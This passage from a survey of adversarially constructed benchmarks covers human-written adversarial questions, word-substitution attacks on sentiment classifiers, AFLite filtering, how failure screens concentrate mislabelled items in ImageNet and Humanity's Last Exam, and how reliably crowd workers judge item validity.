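On the adversarial questions, people score 59 points higher than UnifiedQA and 18 points higher than the other eight models. Those eight were not used to select the questions, so their 14-point drop is a better estimate of how much harder the adversarial questions are for models in general. UnifiedQA scores above zero because workers could still submit a question after failing three times to fool it.

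The voting rule affects the human score even when the voters are new. On the adversarial questions for which both deciding votes matched the writer's answer, human accuracy was 92.0% and the eight models averaged 70.5%. This stricter rule raised human accuracy by six points and the models' average by three. Some of this gain must come from removing bad questions and some from removing questions that people find hard, but it is impossible to tell from the votes alone how much each contributes.

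### What the writers produce

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined the reasoning that Adversarial NLI requires. One linguist spent several hundred hours labelling each of the 3,200 development items with one or more kinds of reasoning. A second expert labelled 200 of them and agreed with the first on 92% of the decisions about broad categories.

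| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inference, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Wordplay, implication and reordered sentences | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

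The halving of numerical items came mostly from the new kinds of passage added in the third round. Only 3.5% of the fiction items and 17% of the news items are numerical, compared with 39.7% of the Wikipedia items, a share that works out at about 40% in the third round as well. Williams and colleagues expect writers to focus on whatever the current model finds hard, and the next model, trained on those items, to improve at it. If that had caused most of the drop, numerical items would have become less common on Wikipedia passages too.

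AdversarialQA gives somewhat better evidence that the content of the questions depends on the model being attacked, because all its passages come from Wikipedia. Bartolo and colleagues hand-classified 100 questions written against each of three models. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions for BiDAF, which was poor at them, but only 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa.

Bartolo and colleagues describe the adversarial questions as more diverse than ordinary ones, while Sugawara and colleagues found that adversarial writers concentrate on a few types, such as "how many" questions and the generic "which of the following is correct?" Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with SQuAD, where the passage states 57% of the answers almost word for word, so most other question sets would look diverse by comparison. Sugawara and colleagues told both of their groups to write challenging questions,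 so their result is a better guide to the effect of the live model itself.

Harder passages did not produce questions with a larger gap between human and model accuracy. Sugawara and colleagues took passages from seven sources and defined question difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of the eight models. This gap had almost no correlation with passage length (0.01) and a slightly negative correlation with reading grade (−0.08). It was 19.0 points for simple children's stories and 15.5 for passages from graduate entrance exams. Difficult prose may also lower human scores, which were 91.4% on the children's stories and 84.1% on narratives from Project Gutenberg, a library of older books.

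The linguist disagreed with the official label on 2% to 3% of the Adversarial NLI items and thought that several labels were defensible on about another 3%. Both figures are probably too low, because the linguist could see the official labels. These items hardly mattered when the best system of 2019 scored 55% overall, but they could account for much of a far stronger model's errors.

Some labels are also no longer correct. One passage describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The official answer is entailment, which was right when the item was written in 2019. The original model answered contradiction and was marked wrong, but that answer would now be correct, because in 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old. Verifiers checked only whether a label was correct when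 they voted, and nobody has counted how many of the items about ages depend on the date.

### People against attack programs

Writers who compose a whole item can choose an answer to suit it. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, removed that freedom by giving 43 workers existing film reviews. The workers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words, as TextFooler does, while preserving meaning and grammar. They could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews and of attacks by four programs on the same 170 reviews. The fourth column is the product of the two before it, and is approximate because the analysis left out texts that the raters placed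 exactly in the middle of the scale.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the original sentiment | Fooled it and kept the sentiment | Average queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

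People were by far the most efficient attackers, but they were also the most likely to invalidate the test item by changing its meaning. Without the constraints, they had fooled the classifier 86% of the time. Even when they were explicitly told to preserve the meaning, other readers found that two in five of their successful edits no longer expressed the original opinion. People trying to change a classifier's verdict probably edit the words that carry the opinion, then miss the change in meaning because they remember the original sentence. The pay may have contributed, since workers received a flat $12.40 with no bonus for edits that preserved the meaning. Among the edits that kept the sentiment, readers found the human ones about as natural as the machine-generated ones.

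TextFooler's 93% is far above the validity rates that Hauser and colleagues estimated, but they judged meaning, while these raters judged sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning, but readers still gave the full review the most negative rating possible. A long review expresses its opinion many times, so reversing one phrase need not change the overall rating.

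### Does training on these items help elsewhere?

Researchers often collect adversarial items as training data, in the hope that models will learn to read better in general. It is hard to tell from existing sets whether this works, because they differ in their writers and passages as well as in whether a model was present. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) therefore ran a randomized experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 writers to fool the model BERT, to fool the model ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model. All three groups saw the same passages and wrote five questions on each for the same base pay, plus 15 cents for every question that fooled the model.

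For the comparison with BERT, Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions, matched passage by passage. One held only the questions that fooled BERT. Another held a random choice from the same writers, whether or not the questions had fooled it, and the last came from the writers who had no model. These are the exact-match scores of RoBERTa after training on each:

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on ordinary questions |
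|---|---|---|
| Written against BERT, successes only | 49.2 | 67.9 |
| Written against BERT, random choice | 48.0 | 72.5 |
| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial questions but reduced it on ordinary ones, and the same pattern appeared on other datasets. On the three parts of AdversarialQA, RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled the live model scored 6 to 9 points higher than RoBERTa trained on ordinary questions. But across 12 existing question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse than those trained on ordinary ones.

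Most of the benefit came from how people write when they are trying to fool a model. Training on a random sample of their questions raised scores on the adversarial test by 5.1 points over training on ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model added another 1.2 points but lowered scores on ordinary questions by 4.6. When the model being trained was BERT or ELECTRA, keeping only those questions did slightly worse than the random sample even on the adversarial test. Bad questions may be part of the reason, since the bonus did not depend on whether a question was sound and validators checked only about a fifth of them.

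Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round was too few, so in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) they ran 20 rounds of inference items on just ten paragraphs. Each round collected 550 hypotheses for each of three methods: writing without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. Here the bonus did depend on verification, which required three workers to agree on the label, or four out of five if the first three did not. This rule kept 70% of the hypotheses written without a model and 63% of those written against the retrained one.

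For the first four rounds, training on ordinary items gave the best results on a separate test. By the twentieth round, the model trained on items written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary items, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%. The extra rounds may explain the contrast with Kaushik and colleagues, but the bonus and the stricter verification differed too. The test used the same ten paragraphs as the training, so the result does not show that models would read unfamiliar texts better.

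Both experiments measure what a model learns from adversarial items, not whether those items make a fair test. Questions on a narrow weakness may measure it well even if they teach a model little about anything else, and useful training data can make a misleading test if the items were selected because the model failed them. Still, training on adversarial questions can lower accuracy on ordinary ones, so the two kinds evidently differ, and test makers cannot use a score on one in place of a score on the other. If the effort to fool a model accounts for most of what is distinctive about the writing, test makers could also ask people to attack a model and then keep every valid item, including those the model answered correctly. That would preserve much of the inventive writing without selecting for the model's failures.

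Wallace and colleagues went further and left the model out when building their own test, so no model's mistakes decided which items stayed in. Eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses meant to be challenging. Fifteen workers labelled each one, and the team dropped the 21 items on which nine or fewer workers chose the official label. The team then measured human accuracy at 93.2% using five new labels per item, separate from those used for screening.

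### Estimating difficulty from many answers

A set collected this way will contain some items that are hard for everyone and some that are easy for everyone. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a measure, AdvScore, for finding out whether items defeat models while remaining clear and answerable for people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of those who answer and the difficulty of the questions together. In its usual two-parameter form, the chance that subject $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

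$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the subject's skill, $\theta_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ says how sharply the item separates skilled subjects from unskilled ones. The subjects can be people or models. With $\gamma_j = 1$ and $\theta_j = 1$, a subject of skill 2 succeeds 73% of the time and one of skill 0 succeeds 27% of the time.

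Unlike an attack success rate, this uses human answers and allows for differences in skill among the people who gave them. It can also flag suspect items. If skilled subjects miss an item more often than unskilled ones, the fitted $\gamma_j$ is negative, and a wrong official answer is a likely explanation.

The estimates still depend on whose answers are used. If the 90 items in the example above were scored with the same answers that selected them, every item would look impossible for models and trivial for people. If the original errors were slips, answers from new people and new models would show no difference between the two groups.

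## Does keeping what models get wrong collect wrong answer keys?

A failure screen keeps only the items that models get wrong, including items whose official answer is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a wolf but is labelled "husky". A model that recognises the wolf is marked wrong, so the screen keeps the photograph, just as it keeps a correctly labelled photograph of a husky that the model can't make out because snow half hides it. Adding more models to the screen raises the share of mislabelled items, because one of the models will probably recognise the hidden husky and remove that photograph, while every competent model will call the wolf a wolf and leave the mislabelled photograph in the set.

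Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calls the result error enrichment and describes it with a short formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the original pool, $f$ the share of all items that survive the screen, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled items that survive. In a pool of $N$ items, $\pi c N$ wrongly labelled ones survive, out of $fN$ survivors altogether. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is therefore

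$$\theta = \frac{\pi c N}{f N} = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

This is higher than $\pi$ whenever $c$ is larger than $f$, which means whenever wrongly labelled items survive more often than items in general.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 items, 500 have wrong answer keys. A model answers 90% of the 9,500 sound items correctly and disagrees with 95% of the wrong keys, so it is marked wrong on 950 sound items and 475 unsound ones. Keeping only those items raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 33%. If the model instead answers 99% of the sound items correctly, only 95 of them are kept with the same 475 unsound ones, and the share rises to 83%. The better model therefore produces a smaller set that looks harder but in which most answer keys are wrong.

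### AFLite and the items it cannot predict

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is the best-known screen for text. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studied it at length. It is meant to remove items that models can solve from accidental clues, not to find hard items as such. In the inference dataset SNLI, for example, RoBERTa chose the right label out of three 72% of the time when it saw only the second sentence of each pair.

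AFLite begins by training a model on a small sample of the data, a tenth in the case of SNLI, and setting that sample aside. The model then turns each remaining item into a list of numbers. AFLite splits these items at random many times. After each split, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and has it predict the labels of the other part. Item $i$ then receives a predictability score:

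$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{number of times the classifiers predict } i\text{'s official label}}{\text{number of predictions for } i}$$

In each round, AFLite removes the highest-scoring items above a threshold, up to a fixed number. It repeats this on the remaining items until too few qualify or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

AFLite will often keep an item with a wrong label, because classifiers trained on the other items tend to predict its true label, which gives it a low score. One experiment by Le Bras and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They generated points in two classes, flipped some of the labels, and found that AFLite removed most of the flipped points. But AFLite removes an item only if the classifiers predict its official label, so these points must have carried clues that matched the flipped labels. The experiment had deliberately added artificial clues, which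 real labelling mistakes need not have.

The SNLI results depend on which model supplies the numbers used for filtering. In the table, each filter is named after that model, and the scores are accuracies on the filtered data.

| Filter | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| GloVe word vectors (weakest) | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa (strongest) | 62.6 | 77.8 |

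The human scores come from the five labels that workers gave each item when SNLI was made, so a lower score means that individual workers agreed less often with the official label. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter removes some genuinely easy items along with the ones that contain clues. That is plausible, but the score would also fall if the filter left a larger share of ambiguous or mislabelled items.

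### Eighteen filters, four test sets

Le Bras and colleagues filtered training and test data together. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect of filtering the test set alone. They trained the linear classifiers only on training data and used them to remove predictable test items. They repeated this with 18 adversary models on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then scored separately trained versions of the same 18 models on every filtered set.

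Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for all but the weakest models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%. On three of the datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger, perhaps because a weak adversary selects items that weak models' shared, crude heuristics get wrong.

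The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on SNLI and MNLI. Chance could explain some of this. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, with an average gap of only 0.6 points, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But when the adversary and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, the tested model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose, which is hard to attribute to chance. The same kind of penalty appeared in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the items that people wrote against RoBERTa.

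Phang and colleagues used the five workers' labels that come with each SNLI and MNLI item to examine what kind of items survive AFLite. Workers' agreement was high on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. It was lower on the items that survived, and it fell further as the filtering model got stronger. The number of survivors did not fall as steadily, so the size of the set alone does not explain the lower agreement.

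Low agreement does not prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues suggest that items with low agreement may be mislabelled, truly ambiguous, or difficult enough for careless people to slip up. Any of these could produce a three-to-two vote. Accuracy against a single label treats all three kinds of item alike, but a test maker would want to keep the difficult items, correct the mislabelled ones, and perhaps score the ambiguous ones against the whole spread of human answers, as Phang and colleagues propose.

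### How many survivors are mislabelled?

Counting wrong labels requires a pool of images whose right labels are already known. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, nearly meets this requirement because two teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. For ReImageNet, published in 2026, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. For the older ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. Guo uses ReImageNet as the main standard and counts a label as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% by this standard and 15.7% by ReaL's.

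Guo ran 103 public classifiers on these images and tried hundreds of screens, varying how many models had to fail and on how many views of each image. Requiring only ResNet-50 to fail keeps about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Requiring all 66 classifiers in the main group to fail keeps 1,892 images, or 3.8%. ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of these and found that 61% had a wrong label. The figure is 69% under ReaL's labels.

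The formula gives the survival rates behind that figure:

$$c = \frac{\theta f}{\pi} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.038}{0.111} \approx 0.21$$

About 21% of the mislabelled images survive the screen. Survivors make up 3.8% of the whole set, and 39% of them are correctly labelled, so correctly labelled survivors are about 1.5% of the set. Correctly labelled images make up 88.9% of the set, so only about 1.7% of them survive. The screen removes most mislabelled images because at least one of the 66 classifiers gives the same wrong answer as the label. Most survivors are mislabelled only because the screen removes an even larger share of the correctly labelled images.

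Another 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have named another object in the image. Only 204 images, or 11%, are hard in the intended sense, meaning that they have a correct label and show one labelled object, yet every model gets them wrong.

For comparison, Guo ranked all the images by the 66 classifiers' confidence in the official label, a method researchers use to find labelling errors, and took as many from the bottom as the screen had selected. Of these images, 58% had wrong labels, slightly fewer than the screen's 61%, and the two sets shared 77% of their images. A strict failure screen therefore does nearly the same job as an error detector, but the test maker keeps the selected images in the test.

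### A curve and its misses

How a screen becomes strict seems to matter less than how strict it is. Across 462 screens, Guo found that a single curve gives the share of wrong labels with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

$$\theta \approx 1.3\,\pi f^{-0.47}$$

Each time the share of examples that survive filtering halves, the share of survivors with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.39. For the single ResNet-50, the curve gives 29% wrong labels, and the measured share is 28%. For all 66 classifiers, it gives 67%, and the measured share is 61%.

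It also fits screens built from models that weren't used to fit it. The average error was 2.5 points for 22 models that match images with text and 2.2 points for 14 models trained on very large image collections, though the photographs were the same. Guo also tried the selection rules of three published test sets on ImageNet's validation images, and a strict screen on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images that other researchers gathered using ImageNet's original procedure. The predictions in this table come from curves fitted separately to each way of tightening a screen.

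| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, predicted | Wrong labels, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: the model CLIP fails on 324 zoomed crops | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: ResNet-50, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten crops | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2: all 66 classifiers fail | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

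The curve was too low for the strictest screens on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, yet the strictest screens built from its best classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. The likely reason is the same as in the invented pool above, where the model was right on 99% of sound items. CIFAR-10's classifiers let through about as many of the wrong labels as ImageNet's do, but they make hardly any mistakes on correctly labelled pictures, so few of those pass the screens.

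Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, the share of a model's apparent mistakes that are really wrong labels rises with its accuracy, from 18% for AlexNet, the weakest, to 42% for the best. Guo points out that this partly restates the curve, since a more accurate model also lets fewer images through. Either way, a test set built from the mistakes of today's more accurate models will tend to contain a larger share of wrong labels than one built with weaker models.

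ImageNet-A's rule misses the curve's prediction in the other direction, because its model could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. With all 1,000 available, the same rule lets through 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label, which is close to what the curve predicts. The formula helps to explain the difference, given that 6.5% of the labels in these 200 classes are wrong. Restricting the choice of answers cuts the survival rate of mislabelled images from about 30% to 9%, and that of correctly labelled ones from about 5% to 2%. Both rates fall by roughly two-thirds, so the screen becomes much stricter but the share of wrong labels among the survivors hardly changes. A screen's strictness is therefore a good predictor of that share only if the models can choose freely among the answers.

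Guo's one direct test outside image classification used VQA v2, a collection of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% of the official answers were disputed, compared with 66% among the questions that six models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the results of the 27 screens Guo tried with an average error of 1.6 points.

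A disputed answer may still be right, though. For the question "What is this man doing?" the official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "science", "examining" or "looking at something". None of these is wrong, and a model that answers "examining specimen" has not obviously failed. The questions that the VQA screens collect are closer to the low-agreement examples that Phang and colleagues found in text than to the wrongly labeled images in ImageNet.

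### Do the wrong labels change who wins?

Wrong labels could lower all models' scores about equally without changing their ranking. Guo checked this on the half of the published ImageNet-Hard set that comes from ImageNet. Accepting ReImageNet's classes in addition to the original label raises the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gives credit for matching a wrong label. A stricter method accepts only classes that are in the picture and leaves out pictures that contain no ImageNet class. On the remaining images, the same model's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance.

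The one-point change combines a gain of about nine points with a loss of about eight. Under strict scoring, 26% of the model's original errors become correct and 13% of its original successes become errors. In the successes it loses, the model's answer had matched a class that is not in the picture. Models may learn such answers from ImageNet's training images, if people mislabelled those in similar ways.

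The ranking of the 103 models hardly changes. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.93 between the original ranking and the strictly corrected one, and no top-ten model moves by more than two places. On this evidence, wrong labels affect what a score means much more than they affect which model ranks higher.

Comparisons between kinds of models are less reliable. Researchers sometimes ask whether a model does better on a hard set than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-Hard, models that match images with text originally did 3.7 points worse than predicted. After corrections to the whole set, they did 2.1 points better than predicted. This reversal depends partly on corrections that language models supplied. On the half that people had relabelled, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4. CLIP, a model of this kind, was used to select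 the images, so the wrong labels may have lowered the scores of similar models more than those of other models.

### Does human checking undo the enrichment?

The screens that Guo tried on relabelled images had no human check. Published test sets usually do, and three of them allow a comparison.

AdVQA is a set of questions that people wrote about photographs to fool a live model. Its builders showed each question, with the model's answer, to two more annotators, who judged whether the model was right and whether the question could be answered from the picture. A third annotator settled disagreements, and a question stayed only if two people called it valid. Guo expected more disputed answers in AdVQA than in VQA v2 but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). The difference also appears among questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no (19.7% against 33.4%), so the mix of question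 types does not explain it.

The validity check is a natural explanation, but Guo proposed it only after seeing the result, and other explanations are possible. People wrote new questions for AdVQA, about different photographs. Writers who have to convince other people that the model was wrong also have a reason to ask questions with definite answers. Separating these causes would require the questions that the annotators rejected. If many of those had disputed answers, the check explains the result.

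ImageNet-A began with photographs from the web that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. People then picked out the ones that clearly showed a single object. Guo had one volunteer judge 200 of the released images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found wrong labels in 10% of those, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is about the same as ImageNet's 11.1%, so there is no sign that keeping model errors raised the share of wrong labels, but the result doesn't clearly rule it out. The fairer comparison is with the same 200 classes of ImageNet, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. The 10% is higher than that, but the interval includes both rates. Counting the 60 undecided images as all correct or all wrong gives a range of 7% to 37%.

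ImageNet-A's screen was less likely to collect wrong labels than its strictness suggests, because the choice of answers was restricted. On ImageNet's own images, the rule produced 24% wrong labels, compared with the 60% that the curve predicts. If the web photographs behaved similarly, the people who selected images by hand only had to reduce the share from about 24% to 10%. This is a rough estimate, because the original screen also used a second classifier and started with different pictures.

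ImageNet-Hard's labels were also checked, but many are still wrong. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. Guo matched 5,464 of its images to ImageNet originals on which ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision. For 32% of them, the picture shows none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. The volunteer found wrong labels in 41% of images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources, mainly sketches and photographs of household objects in odd positions. Some of those images may show objects that nobody could recognise from the picture.

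Comparing the 32% with the 54% that ImageNet-Hard's rule produced on ImageNet's images does not show how much removing 2,280 images in the clean-up helped, because the test run evidently did not reproduce what the builders did. When Guo accepted several answers per image, as ImageNet-Hard did, the rule kept only about 600 of the 50,000 images, while the released set has thousands from ImageNet.

AdVQA and ImageNet-A included an item only if a person approved it, while ImageNet-Hard's builders removed only the images they found debatable. This difference fits the results, but the three test sets also differ in their images, tasks and models, so comparing them can't establish that it is the cause.

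Guo's relabelled images show more cleanly that approval can work. The screen selected the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and 42% of these had a wrong label. Guo kept only the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled class and nothing else. The average accuracy of 36 models not used in the screen was 22% on the unchecked images and 44% on the confirmed ones, compared with 79% on the full validation set. The confirmed images were still hard, so the screen had found real difficulty as well as label errors. But confirming them took two complete relabellings, and fewer than one image in twelve passed.

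### Humanity's Last Exam

Checking an image label takes a few seconds and ordinary eyesight, but only a specialist could answer many of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they built HLE by screening for questions that models got wrong and then having experts review them.

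Contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, had to test each question on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before submitting it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

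About 19% of attempts therefore passed the screen. An attempt was very likely to pass if the contributor's own answer was wrong, since a model would have had to make the same mistake to match it. If all such questions passed, $c$ would be 1 and the formula would give $\theta = \pi/0.19$, so a 5% rate of wrong answers among the attempts would become about 27% among the questions sent to reviewers. This is only an illustration, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and nobody has measured how often their answers were initially wrong.

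One exam question shows how this can happen. Some systems speed up a language model by having a "draft" model propose words that a "target" model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of proposals the target should be expected to accept when the same model is used for both roles. The official answer was less than 1, on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory, the answer is exactly 1. A model that reasoned correctly from the definition would have been marked wrong, which would have made the question more likely to be included in the exam.

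HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In a first round, one to three of them graded each question against a standard rubric and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. But the reviewers were "not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the solutions. They judged whether a question followed the guidelines, which required it to be precise, unambiguous and hard to look up, with a short answer. A question can meet all of these requirements and still have a wrong official answer. To check the answer, a reviewer would often have had to solve a research-level problem, whereas AdVQA's checkers could look at the picture.

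The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, knew of this weakness. Before release, they had students from leading American universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions, and used the first round to find and remove similar faults elsewhere. They estimated the remaining rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. After release, they paid people to report errors.

An outside audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, found more wrong answers among the text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 of these questions with a research program and independent experts. Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of vetted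 questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

HLE's organisers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found disagreement on about 18% when several reviewers considered each question and its author could respond. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so a good part of the gap between the two audits comes from the rule for counting an error. The organisers also argue that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience, and they describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. This is a fair objection to relying on a single expert or a literature search, although an author defending a question is not neutral.

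For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, their own specialists and several language models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions concern only the written explanation, which has no effect on a model's score, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the exam is wrong.

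Their model scores allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.0 points. On all the text-only questions, it rose 9.95 points. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong answers is lower than 26% among the questions that Zhai and colleagues could resolve. The uncertain questions may contain more wrong answers.

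The corrected questions were also easier than the rest for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the corrected questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 40%. We would expect this if many of the corrected questions had got into the exam because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. Another possible explanation is that the corrections lean towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues' experts made the final decisions, but models' answers were used to find suspect questions and suggest repairs.

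As with ImageNet-Hard, the corrections preserved the models' ranking, though here they broke one tie. They raised all seven models' scores by between 8 and 12 points on the full set. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%.

The organisers planned for this with HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version that researchers could switch to once models came close to that limit. Even if only 5% of the official answers were still wrong after the updates, they could account for up to half the errors of a model that scored 90%.

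## How reliable are crowd workers, and language models, as judges of validity?

Correcting an answer key requires a judge who can spot its errors. Crowd workers did this for most of the test sets described so far, and language models now do part of it. Which items they accept depends a good deal on what the benchmark's makers ask them.

### Rating, comparing and answering blind

Suppose a film review reads "a tense, absorbing thriller that I would gladly see again", and an attack changes "absorbing" to "exhausting". A worker who rates fluency sees only the altered text and will accept it because it is good English. A worker who compares it with the original will probably reject it because the two words mean different things. A worker who answers blind sees the altered review without its official label. The ending still makes the review positive, so the worker's answer matches the label and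 the item passes. If the attack had produced "a tence, absorbing thriler" instead, only the fluency rater would have objected.

Judges who compare an altered text with the original may approve text that a fresh reader couldn't understand, because they already know what the damaged word should be. Blind answering avoids this problem, but a wrong answer could mean either that the item is damaged or that it is hard.

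Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked crowd workers all three questions about reviews altered by three attacks. Workers saw the original and altered versions when they judged whether one was a good paraphrase of the other. They saw only the altered version when they rated how natural it read and when they labeled its sentiment as positive, negative or "cannot tell". As a baseline, they also answered the naturalness and sentiment questions for 50 unaltered reviews.

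Attacks that did well on one of the three questions did not always do well on the others. At its strongest setting, TextFooler produced reviews that read slightly more naturally than the originals, yet Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. HotFlip, which swaps a few words, kept most of the original wording, but workers found its results poor paraphrases.

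To keep out careless workers, Xu and colleagues answered a tenth of the items themselves and used those as controls. Workers had to answer at least eight of ten questions correctly in an opening quiz. Every later page of ten questions included one more hidden control, and workers had to keep their accuracy at 80% to continue.

A ten-question quiz stops guessers but only roughly separates accurate workers from inaccurate ones. Someone who guesses among three options passes 0.3% of the time, but a worker who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of passing, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of failing. The controls also measure agreement with the researchers. This is harmless when a review is plainly positive, but whether a sentence is "somewhat" a good paraphrase is more a matter of opinion, and there the quiz favours workers who share the researchers' opinion.

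### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy asked similar questions on a larger scale in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They ran nine word-level attacks on short film and business reviews and recruited 378 people, 200 of them through Prolific. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, participants compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each alteration preserved the meaning.

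| Attack | Readers gave the official label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
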